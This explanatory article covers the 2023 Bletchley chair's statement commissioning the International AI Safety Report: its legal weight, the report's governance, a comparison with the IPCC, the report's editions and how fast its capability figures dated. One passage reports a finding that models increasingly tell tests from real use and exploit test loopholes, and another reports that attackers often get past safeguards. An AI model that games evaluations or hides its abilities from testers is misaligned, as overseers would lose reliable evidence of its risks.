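# The Bletchley Park Chair's Statement on a "State of the Science" Report on Frontier AI

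## What did the Statement say, and what did it commit countries to?

The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), hereafter the Statement, is a short text issued on 2 November 2023, at the close of the first international summit on AI safety. In it, the UK announced that the countries at the summit had agreed to support an independent scientific report on the most capable AI systems and their risks, to be chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner. That report is now published as the International AI Safety Report. The Statement is a chair's statement, which the host of a meeting issues in its own name to record what the meeting agreed, and which the participants do not sign.

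### The summit and Sunak's proposal

About 150 people met at Bletchley Park, the wartime home of Britain's codebreakers, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they included ministers, company heads, academics and people from civil society. The UK government's introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused the summit on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems whose aims might not match those of the people who built them. The government left bias, misinformation and mass automation mostly to other forums.

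Both risks concerned what the UK called "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". In a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The definition is relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

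The idea of a report came from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to deal with them together without one. He said he would propose a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for the world's governments.

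The Statement built on the Bletchley Declaration, which the countries had agreed the day before, on the summit's first day. In the Declaration, published by the UK as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their agenda was to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks, maintain it as capabilities grew, and develop policies in each country in light of those risks. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The Declaration does not mention a report, a panel or a chair, all of which the Statement introduced the next day.

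### The text, clause by clause

The Statement is about 330 words long, excluding its list of countries. It opens with the countries' agreement to support the development of an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK presented this as part of the commitment to a shared understanding of the risks in the previous day's Declaration.

The Statement does not define "international", "inclusive" or "independent". The advisory panel gives some meaning to "international" and "inclusive", because it is open to countries that did not attend the summit. The meaning of "independent" is less clear, since the UK chose the chair and provides the staff, and government representatives give the advice. It most naturally means that the scientists decide what goes into the report, but the UK did not write that in the Statement.

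Bengio chairs the report, supported by a "diverse group of leading AI academics". The Statement gives their number only as "an appropriate number" and does not specify who selects them. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the attending countries and "other partner countries" advises. This differs from Sunak's speech, which described a panel of nominees that would itself publish the report. Under the Statement, the nominees advise, and a chair chosen by one government leads the work.

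The report was meant to "facilitate a shared science-based understanding" of frontier AI risks and to sustain that understanding as capabilities increase, within a "narrowly defined scope". Bengio's team was to review the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, summarise the best of it, and identify where research was most needed. The team was not to run experiments or test models itself.

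Research on advanced AI is hard to select if it must be both the "latest" and the "best". *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that researchers often publish important work outside peer review because the field moves so fast, and that companies keep much of the most current data private. A team that accepts only well-vetted papers will be out of date, but one that accepts everything new will have trouble vouching for its sources. The Statement gives no guidance on how much vetting to require.

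The report may not make "policy or regulatory recommendations", though it is meant to inform domestic and international policy. Pouget and colleagues give the usual reason for such a rule, which is that an assessment without recommendations can more easily keep its scientific credibility and stay out of geopolitical disputes. At Bletchley, the UK government recorded suggestions that developers should have to prove models safe before deploying them, and a debate over whether open-source models helped or harmed safety. It left both issues to future sessions. A report that took sides on them would have struggled to keep the support of all the countries at the summit.

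Under the Statement's closing clauses, the report has to come out before the next AI Safety Summit. It should inform and complement other international work, including work by the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that researches AI. The wording is firmer for the UN's AI advisory body, whose activity the report's analysis "will inform". The UK also undertakes to set up a secretariat for the chair and the panel.

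### What kind of commitment it was

The Statement has no signatures. An editor's note at the end lists the countries under the words "The countries represented were", so strictly speaking the list records attendance. The same is true of the Declaration, although a minister told Parliament a week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that 28 governments had "signed" it.

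Whether a text binds states under international law depends mainly on what they intended, and lawyers look to the wording for evidence of that. The Statement's first sentence uses the word "agreed", which might mislead them. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, treats "agree" and "agreed" as marks of a treaty. At a workshop on non-binding instruments, Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, also listed "agree" as a treaty word and offered "accept", "approve" or "decide" for other texts (Hill, 2024).

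That word does not make the Statement a treaty, because the UK was using it to report, in its own voice, what the others had done. The text has no articles or date of entry into force, and "support" is too vague for anyone to prove a breach. A country that did nothing for the report would have broken no law, but its reputation might have suffered. Non-binding texts work through this kind of pressure, and the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* acknowledges that they "may carry significant moral or political weight".

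The Statement's commitments were light and uneven. Only the first of its twelve sentences gives the countries anything new to do, which is to support the development of a report. The UK, by contrast, "has commissioned" Bengio and "will stand up" the secretariat. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, its science ministry commissioned him.

British accounts from the same day differ on how much the other countries had committed to. In that summary, all the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative", which is weaker than agreeing to support it, but a few pages later their digital ministers "commit to working together" on the report, which is stronger. The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) says the countries had agreed that Bengio would lead the work, which suggests they had helped choose him. Sunak (2023) went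 furthest, announcing in his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that "every country has committed to nominate experts". The Statement contains no such promise, and although it provides for a panel of representatives, it does not specify who must send one.

Later descriptions were stronger still. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio attributes his role to an "international mandate" and a "resolution taken by 30 countries". The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the attending nations "mandated" the report, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says thirty jurisdictions commissioned it. Pouget and colleagues stay closer to the Statement's text, writing that the UK commissioned the report and the other countries supported it. The UK government's page for the interim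 edition also names only the UK as the commissioner. The difference matters because governments that commission a report can be expected to pay for it and answer for it, and on the Statement's wording only the UK had put itself in that position.

### Twenty-nine states and the European Union

The list at the end of the Statement names twenty-nine states and the European Union. The states include China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and the UK. The EU counts as a "country" because a note extends the word to international organisations acting within their powers.

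The Declaration, issued the day before, originally listed 28 states and the EU. The Statement lists the same names plus Mexico, and neither document includes an explanation for the difference. Mexico and Chile were both missing from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees last updated on 31 October, although Chile is on both November texts. New Zealand was on the attendance list but on neither text, and it joined the Declaration only on 23 October 2024. The Declaration therefore now has 29 states too, including New Zealand but not Mexico.

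These small differences explain much of the confusion over numbers. "Twenty-eight countries" is correct for the original Declaration, but it is correct for the Statement only if the UK is counted separately, as it seems to be when Pouget and colleagues write that the UK "led" 28 countries and the EU. "Thirty jurisdictions" is correct. Bengio's figure of "thirty countries" plus the EU and the UN fits the advisory panel as it later formed, not the list at Bletchley.

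The presence of both China and the United States mattered to the host. Sunak had defended inviting China against critics at home, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. But China did not take part in the other agreement of 2 November, which readers sometimes confuse with this one, and neither did Mexico or India. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is also a chair's statement, about testing new AI models before and after their release. Only ten states and the EU took part, with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Sunak called these governments "like-minded". They planned to invest in public testing and to share results with one another where they safely could, which is closer to oversight of companies than anything in the "State of the Science" text.

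Another chair's text from the same day, the Chair's Summary, covers the whole summit. Its ten pages mix points of agreement with ideas that only some participants held and with the UK's own priorities, so it is weaker evidence than the Statement of what all the countries accepted.

### What the text leaves open

The Statement set up an international scientific assessment of frontier AI but did not define the term. Readers have to rely on the Declaration's definition, which also covers some specialised systems that could cause harm, and it is unclear whether the report was meant to cover those as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), like the other published editions, concerns "general-purpose AI" instead.

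The Statement does not mention funding. The UK offered a secretariat without specifying its budget or duration, and no other country offered anything. The Statement also gives AI companies no role, so it does not oblige them to show Bengio's team their unpublished results.

The Statement also sets no rule for settling disagreements. It does not specify whether panel members who objected to a passage could block it, record a dissent or only voice their objection. The UK filled this gap itself when it wrote the report's procedures in the following months. The Statement does not require governments to reply to the finished report, explain why they have set its findings aside or change any policy.

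The Statement's most awkward gap is that it neither promises a second edition of the report nor gives an end date. The UK refers throughout to one report, due before one summit. But the stated aim is also to "sustain" understanding as capabilities increase, a phrase taken almost word for word from the Declaration, and a single report can't do that for long in a field that changes by the month. Sunak hinted at later editions in his closing speech when he spoke of Bengio chairing the "inaugural" report, but that was his own wording, and the other countries had not agreed to it.

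Even the Statement's one deadline, the next AI Safety Summit, was ambiguous. South Korea had agreed to co-host what the UK government called a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France was to host the next in-person summit in a year. Either could count. Bengio seems to have planned for the earlier one, since Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, reported on 3 November that he was starting a "six-month sprint".

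## How was the commission turned into a working body?

On 1 February 2024, three months after the summit, the UK government published *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (hereafter the Principles and Procedures), which supplied the rules that the Statement lacked. Its 33 short paragraphs cover who writes the report, who advises, and what happens when they disagree. The same day, in the press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, ministers named the advisers and changed the report's title from "State of the Science" to "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety".

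It is unclear how much say other countries had in the rules. Pouget and colleagues wrote that the UK set them "unilaterally". A web page for the January 2025 edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describes them as agreed by the chair and the advisory panel. Both accounts could be true if the UK drafted the rules and the members accepted them on joining. But the UK published the rules and the list of members on the same day, so the panel probably had little chance to negotiate.

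### Chair, writers, panel and Secretariat

The Principles and Procedures give most of the power to the chair, Bengio. He has "final decision-making authority" over the report's scope, the membership of the Writing Group that drafts it, and its content, including the final wording. He also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. The Statement had left the exact scope and the choice of academics open, and he now decides both.

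The Expert Advisory Panel advises Bengio on content. It should meet at least twice during the making of each report, with Bengio in the chair, to comment on drafts, but it has no vote. The rules gave the Declaration's countries a role only in reviewing the report, so Bengio overstated their part when he said in the February press release that they would "all have a hand in its writing". The official description of the panel's role was narrower still by October 2025, when *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two short updates that year, stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

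The Secretariat handles administration, but it also manages the recruitment of writers and advises Bengio on whom to pick. It forms the panel, collates the members' comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. Its staff can therefore shape a report without formal authority over it. The Secretariat is housed in the UK's AI Safety Institute, with support from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The January 2025 edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (hereafter the 2025 Report), names ten Secretariat staff, eight of them from the British institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (the 2026 Report) names fourteen, nine of them from the British institute.

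The rules also let the writers cite work that has not been peer-reviewed if it is "high-quality", a term that the UK did not define. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the Interim Report published that May, gave six criteria for a good source. It makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, answers objections in good faith, describes its methods, admits their limits and has been influential among scientists. The last criterion is poorly suited to a report on the latest research, because new papers have seldom had time to become influential. The writers marked work from AI companies with an asterisk in the reference list, which lets readers allow for the companies' interests.

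Bengio took no input from the private sector for the Interim Report, to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. Reviewers of the 2025 Report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### The panel's members

The first panel had 32 members. All 29 states on the Statement's list nominated someone, as Sunak had said they would, and so did the EU, the United Nations and New Zealand, which was not on the list. According to the Principles and Procedures, seats went to each nation "present" at Bletchley, but the press release of the same day refers to nations "invited", which leaves open whether New Zealand attended. The OECD had joined by January 2025, bringing the total to 33.

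Governments appointed different kinds of members. Brazil, China and India chose professors, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. France, Kenya, Türkiye and the United States sent serving officials. The American member was first Saif Khan of the Commerce Department and later Abby Warren, a lawyer there. The rules do not distinguish between an official's comments on a draft, which may well reflect the government's position, and a professor's, which may be only personal opinion.

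Australia and the Philippines had yet to fill their seats when the UK updated the *International AI Safety Report* list of panel members in July 2025. In the updated list, members are also tasked with "share and promote" work on the findings in their own countries, which does not appear in the 2024 rules. The United States was no longer on the panel for the 2026 Report.

### Settling a disagreement

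When researchers in the field disagree, the writers must explain where and why in the body of the report. They must also state clearly where experts agree. A panel member who objects to the draft itself follows a separate procedure.

The member raises the objection at a panel meeting or in comments on a draft, which the Secretariat collates. Bengio and the Secretariat then look for a text that all the members can accept. If they can't find one, Bengio decides. The panel next receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix. Under the rules, a writer whom Bengio has overruled does not have this option. A member cannot block publication or insist on a deletion at any stage.

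The Interim Report has a page near the back headed "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, who worked at Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He noted that the report acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined, but said its language could leave the impression that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers.

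In his second entry, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI was affecting education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to include the regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also asked for coverage of human rights assessments made before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence "a significant omission".

Neither entry disputes a scientific finding. Seoighe's complaints were about tone and coverage, on which the chair has the final say. The page includes no reply from Bengio, so readers learn why one member objected but not why the text stayed as it was. The silence of the other 31 members does not prove that they agreed with every line. Some may have won changes in earlier drafts, and others may have thought a printed objection not worthwhile.

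Neither the 2025 Report nor the 2026 Report has a "Differing views" section in its table of contents, but someone may still have dissented in a footnote, which the rules also allow. The option to record dissent seems to have remained available after the first report. The Principles and Procedures formally covered only that report, in its interim and final versions, and the UK was supposed to review them before any later one. Yet in July 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* page that hosts them still listed noting dissent among the rules, and the only change in its log is a new list of members.

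### How the IPCC does it

The UK described its principles as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. The UK's process differs most from the IPCC's in what governments do at the end. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. They go through the longer synthesis report section by section. They accept the full scientific chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line.

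De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on her own observation of IPCC sessions, describes how governments approve a summary. This usually takes a week, or two weeks online. Delegates amend the text in tracked changes while the authors sit on a podium and judge each request. Delegates who cannot agree move to a side meeting. If that fails too, governments may record the disagreement in a footnote or agree to delete the passage. Delegates rarely want their country named in the summary, so they usually ask to have their reservations put in the minutes instead. At such a session, an Irish delegate could have held up a sentence over its tone until someone found a version that Ireland would accept.

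Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". A government that has approved a summary is expected not to question it later in climate negotiations. The AI report creates no such expectation. Under the disclaimer in the 2025 Report, its contents do not represent the views of any government that supported it, so a minister can ignore a finding without going back on an earlier approval.

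Governments' ownership of IPCC reports has been weaker in practice than Pachauri suggested. After governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated for the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference, it then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal to "welcome" the report.

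Government involvement also has a serious drawback. De Pryck cites researchers who think that governments weaken the IPCC's summaries with vague terms and caveats, though she adds that most government comments make the text clearer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI but worried about political pressure. An AI version would face similar pressure, since leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their own systems.

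The IPCC process is also slow, with a usual cycle of five to seven years according to Pouget and colleagues, and governments can stall even the planning. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the next reports should come out. In December they settled the 2027 budget but put off the timeline again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

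Bengio's team produced the Interim Report about six months after the summit. His authority also let him make late changes. Work on the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced much stronger test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them under his own name before publication in January. If governments had been approving the text line by line, he would have had to reopen it with all of them. The chair-led design is the better way to publish an accurate account on time when the subject changes this fast, though it is a poor way to make governments feel bound by the report.

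Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single body could do both jobs. They recommended a UN report with deep government involvement, like the IPCC's, alongside a faster annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists.

The academics Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), one of whom had also worked on that paper, later tried to combine the two approaches in one body. They wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while the UN was designing its own panel. They proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, should draft a report every year. A council of 40 member states would then review it. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. Approving the report would take the same majority if the council could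 not reach consensus.

The footnote is much like the one available to Bengio's panel. The vote is meant to prevent the delays that consensus causes, since no single government could hold up a sentence. But 27 of the 40 states could rewrite a sentence against the experts' wishes. In that respect, the scientists might be worse off than at the IPCC, which De Pryck notes would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. Morse and colleagues deliberately accepted some political influence because they expected governments to use a report more if they had approved it.

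### How independent are the writers?

Bengio's panel cannot outvote him, but the UK government has a much larger part in the report than any other government. It chose the chair and provides most of the Secretariat. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credited the support of Britain's science ministry but did not give a sum. The Principles and Procedures made the first two versions Crown copyright, and the 2026 Report is still marked "Crown owned". The address for enquiries is also at the ministry.

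Copyright is the weakest reason to suspect that the UK government influenced the content. The UK released all three editions under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, and owning the copyright doesn't mean the government decided what went into them. The staff and funding are stronger reasons, because a government that can withdraw both can exert influence without a right of veto.

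Bengio says he settled the question of the scientists' independence at the start. In his forewords to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, he wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed they should have "complete independence". Both reports also state that the writers, led by the chair, had "full discretion" over the content. The rules support his account, since they give him, rather than any minister, the final decision on every word.

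The UK goes further on its page for the 2025 Report, claiming that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". But the same passage describes "valuable input" from industry leaders, which the chair and writers "included" where needed. Serving officials from several governments also sat on the panel that commented on drafts. Governments and companies plainly had some influence over the content but did not control it, and the UK's claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to control.

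Outsiders cannot easily check how far the influence went. The Principles and Procedures call for an open process and for the names of contributors, but they do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies. The published report would look the same whether a British official had persuaded a writer to cut a paragraph or the writer had decided to cut it independently.

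## Did the published reports keep to the Statement's terms?

Bengio's team published three editions of the report between May 2024 and February 2026, and two shorter updates in autumn 2025. They met the Statement's deadline and avoided outright policy recommendations. They interpreted the other terms more loosely, especially the "narrowly defined scope". The first two editions covered a wide range of risks, and the third covered fewer.

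### The editions and their names

| Edition | Published | Contributors | Summit it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | Paris, February 2025 |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | Delhi, February 2026 |

The totals include the advisory panel, so the writing teams were much smaller. The one for the 2026 Report had just over 30 members.

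The Interim Report found that experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It also found that every technical method for reducing the risks had limits. By the time of the 2025 Report, the *International AI Safety Report*, new models were doing much better on tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Many companies were also investing in agents, AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight.

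In the 2026 Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call AI's abilities "jagged". The best systems had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. The report's more worrying finding is that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

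The report's title kept changing after the UK first changed it in February 2024. The Interim Report was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2025 Report shortened this to *International AI Safety Report* and kept the longer version as a subtitle. The 2026 Report added the year. "Safety" describes a report about risks better than "State of the Science" did, and a short title with a year suits a series, which the Statement's single report had become by then. The Secretariat's email address still uses the original name.

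### Deadline, synthesis and research priorities

The Interim Report came out in time for the Seoul summit, so it met the Statement's deadline even if "the next AI Safety Summit" meant the earlier of the two then planned. In May 2024 the UK expected to publish the full report in time for the second summit, in France, according to a press release reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The French summit took place about 15 months after Bletchley, rather than the planned 12, and the full report came out shortly before it.

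The Statement also ruled out "new material", limiting the team to summarising existing research. The 2026 Report may have exceeded that limit, because it includes forecasts of AI capabilities and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. In his foreword, Bengio described these as drawing on "new research conducted by" the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which would make them other people's work. But the introduction describes the forecasts as "developed with" the institute and the scenarios as developed with the OECD. If Bengio's team helped to design them, they count as new material.

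This is a small departure from the Statement's terms, and there was a good reason for it. The report notes that projections of AI's performance outside software are scarce, so a strict summary would have contained little on a subject that governments need to plan for. Still, the departure makes the report partly a source of evidence, while the Statement called only for a summary.

The team was also supposed to identify "areas of research priority". Bengio restructured the 2025 Report to highlight gaps in the evidence, and the sections of the 2026 Report routinely describe such gaps. These don't quite amount to priorities, because the passages on how developers build AI and on what it can currently do list what researchers don't know without ranking the items or suggesting which to study first.

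Researchers can't fill some of these gaps by themselves. The main one on AI development is that companies publish little about how they build and test their most advanced models, particularly those they use only internally.

### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

The published reports use the term "general-purpose AI" where the Statement used "frontier AI". The Interim Report explains that it focuses on this type of AI because it had advanced particularly fast. The 2025 Report adds that the risks of general-purpose AI "have been less studied and understood".

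The change of term matters fairly little. The UK had already defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and the 2025 Report concentrates on the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day and on future ones that might be more capable. But the new term does settle whether to include specialised systems, which the Statement left open. The 2026 Report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks.

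The range of risks changed more, expanding well beyond the Bletchley agenda of misuse and loss of control. The Interim Report and the 2025 Report both have sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They also cover the concentration of the AI market in a few companies and the divide between countries that develop AI and those that do not.

The advisory panel seems to have strongly influenced this. In his foreword to the Interim Report, Bengio thanked the panel's members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and wrote that their perspectives had "broadened" the report. Governments of countries without a leading AI company have reason to care about more than the dangers of the newest models. Seoighe, the Irish member who recorded his dissent, wanted even wider coverage.

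It is debatable whether the wider coverage broke the Statement's terms. The UK government limited the report to research on "the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models", but did not say which risks counted. Unfair treatment of job applicants by a frontier model is a risk of frontier AI in the ordinary sense of the words. The Bletchley Declaration also mentioned fairness, accountability and privacy. The first two editions therefore kept to the letter of the Statement, but they covered topics from biological weapons to copyright, and it is hard to call that scope "narrowly defined".

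The 2026 Report returned to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 Report, which also covered subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that high uncertainty makes rigorous analysis especially valuable at the frontier, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. He added that the change followed "extensive consultation".

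Even so, the 2026 Report is broader than the Bletchley agenda. It has a section on jobs and a new one on human autonomy, which covers weakened critical thinking and loneliness among some users of AI companion apps. These problems come at least as much from how many people use AI as from what the latest models can do.

The edition written for the Delhi summit no longer has the section on the global divide in AI research. In a foreword to that edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety was "closely tied to inclusion". He also listed "concentration of power" among the challenges the report reviews, although its table of contents has no section on it.

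### The "evidence dilemma" and the ban on recommendations

The 2025 Report states that it "does not recommend specific policies", and the 2026 Report has a similar disclaimer. The Statement ruled out all policy and regulatory recommendations, so the added word "specific" leaves room for general advice. A few passages come close to it. For example, one heading in the 2026 Report's summary reads "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". This is a finding about which safeguards work, and a government can accept it without requiring any company to act on it. It would become a recommendation if the report added that governments should make layered safeguards compulsory.

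The ministers who write forewords are less careful. Vaishnaw took a policy position when he called fair access to computing power and data "essential", but he did so under his own name.

Bengio and colleagues built the 2026 Report around the "evidence dilemma", which is a harder case. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may come first. Bengio had made much the same point in the 2025 Report, writing that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of AI advances without much scientific evidence.

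The dilemma is a claim about how quickly evidence arrives, and readers can test it like any other claim in the report. A government that prefers to wait for proof might still object that it amounts to policy advice, because the usual case for waiting is weaker if proof may come too late. But the dilemma also weakens the case for acting now, since early rules may be bad and hard to undo.

The 2026 Report balances the dangers of acting early and of waiting differently in its summary and its introduction. In the summary, acting early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting risks "potentially serious negative impacts", so waiting sounds worse. In the introduction, early measures may be "ineffective or even harmful", and waiting leaves societies open to "potential risks". The introduction is fairer, but unfortunately busy officials are most likely to read the summary.

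Neither version breaks the ban, because both leave the minister to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a law.

### How quickly the findings went out of date

The Statement's aim of sustaining an up-to-date understanding "as capabilities continue to increase" has been the hardest to meet. For example, OpenAI shared results for its o3 model in the eight weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the 2025 Report. The model did much better than any previous one on some of the most difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and it beat many human experts on some of them.

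In his two-page chair's note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. He thought the results suggested that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. He also called research into the safety implications "an urgent priority", which is a clearer research priority than any in the lists of evidence gaps. But he had only OpenAI's early results, and there was no public information about how o3 performed in real use.

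The Key Updates were a more lasting response to the problem. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. The update covers new abilities and reports that the best models were solving over 60% of the problems in a well-known set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024.

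The second update followed in November and dealt with safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. They also found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier. The Statement had not provided for updates between summits, but such updates fit its aim of sustained understanding better than an annual report alone.

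The 2026 Report covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February, about the same delay as the year before. Its coding figures show how much can change in that time.

Those figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length in human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks. Neither horizon measures how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

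The 2026 Report says agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" means 80% of the time, which the Report acknowledges is probably too low for many professional uses. At a 50% success rate, the task length rises to just over two hours, close to the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR posted for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

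Better models had arrived before the report came out. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was already about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 20 February, less than three weeks after the report came out, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, cautions against taking that number literally. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the margin of error ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

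The report also understated the growth rate. It said the length of tasks was doubling about every seven months. Five days before its publication, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or a little over four months.

METR then built a new set of longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2026 Report's half hour, because the two use different success rates. At 50% success in both cases, the increase is about twelve-fold, though even that compares results from two different sets of tasks.

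METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If that still holds, the 80% horizon of half an hour in the 2026 Report would now be roughly six hours, which the Report projected for 2027. The Report also lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, starting with carrying out multi-day projects independently. A 27-hour task takes a human more than three working days, though a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work.

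The horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's doubling times changed little under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour estimate is too high by that factor, the horizon would still be nearly 12 hours, several times the figure in the 2026 Report.

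Equal proportional increases in task length do not always mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking a human 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So the improvement from under ten minutes to half an hour, which the 2026 Report highlights, was a smaller advance than it sounds, and the later growth from two hours upwards was probably a bigger one.

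The 2026 Report's warnings about less well-defined work have stayed accurate longer than its numbers. The Report stressed an "evaluation gap", meaning that AI often does worse in realistic settings than on tests. METR's November study included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these warnings may not stay accurate for long.

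## Who still supports the report, and what has it changed?

By February 2026, the United States had dropped out of the Expert Advisory Panel. In their second Key Update, in November 2025, Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries on the panel. The abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 29, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. China, the UK and every other country on the July 2025 list stayed, and Australia had filled its empty seat.

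### What the American refusal affects

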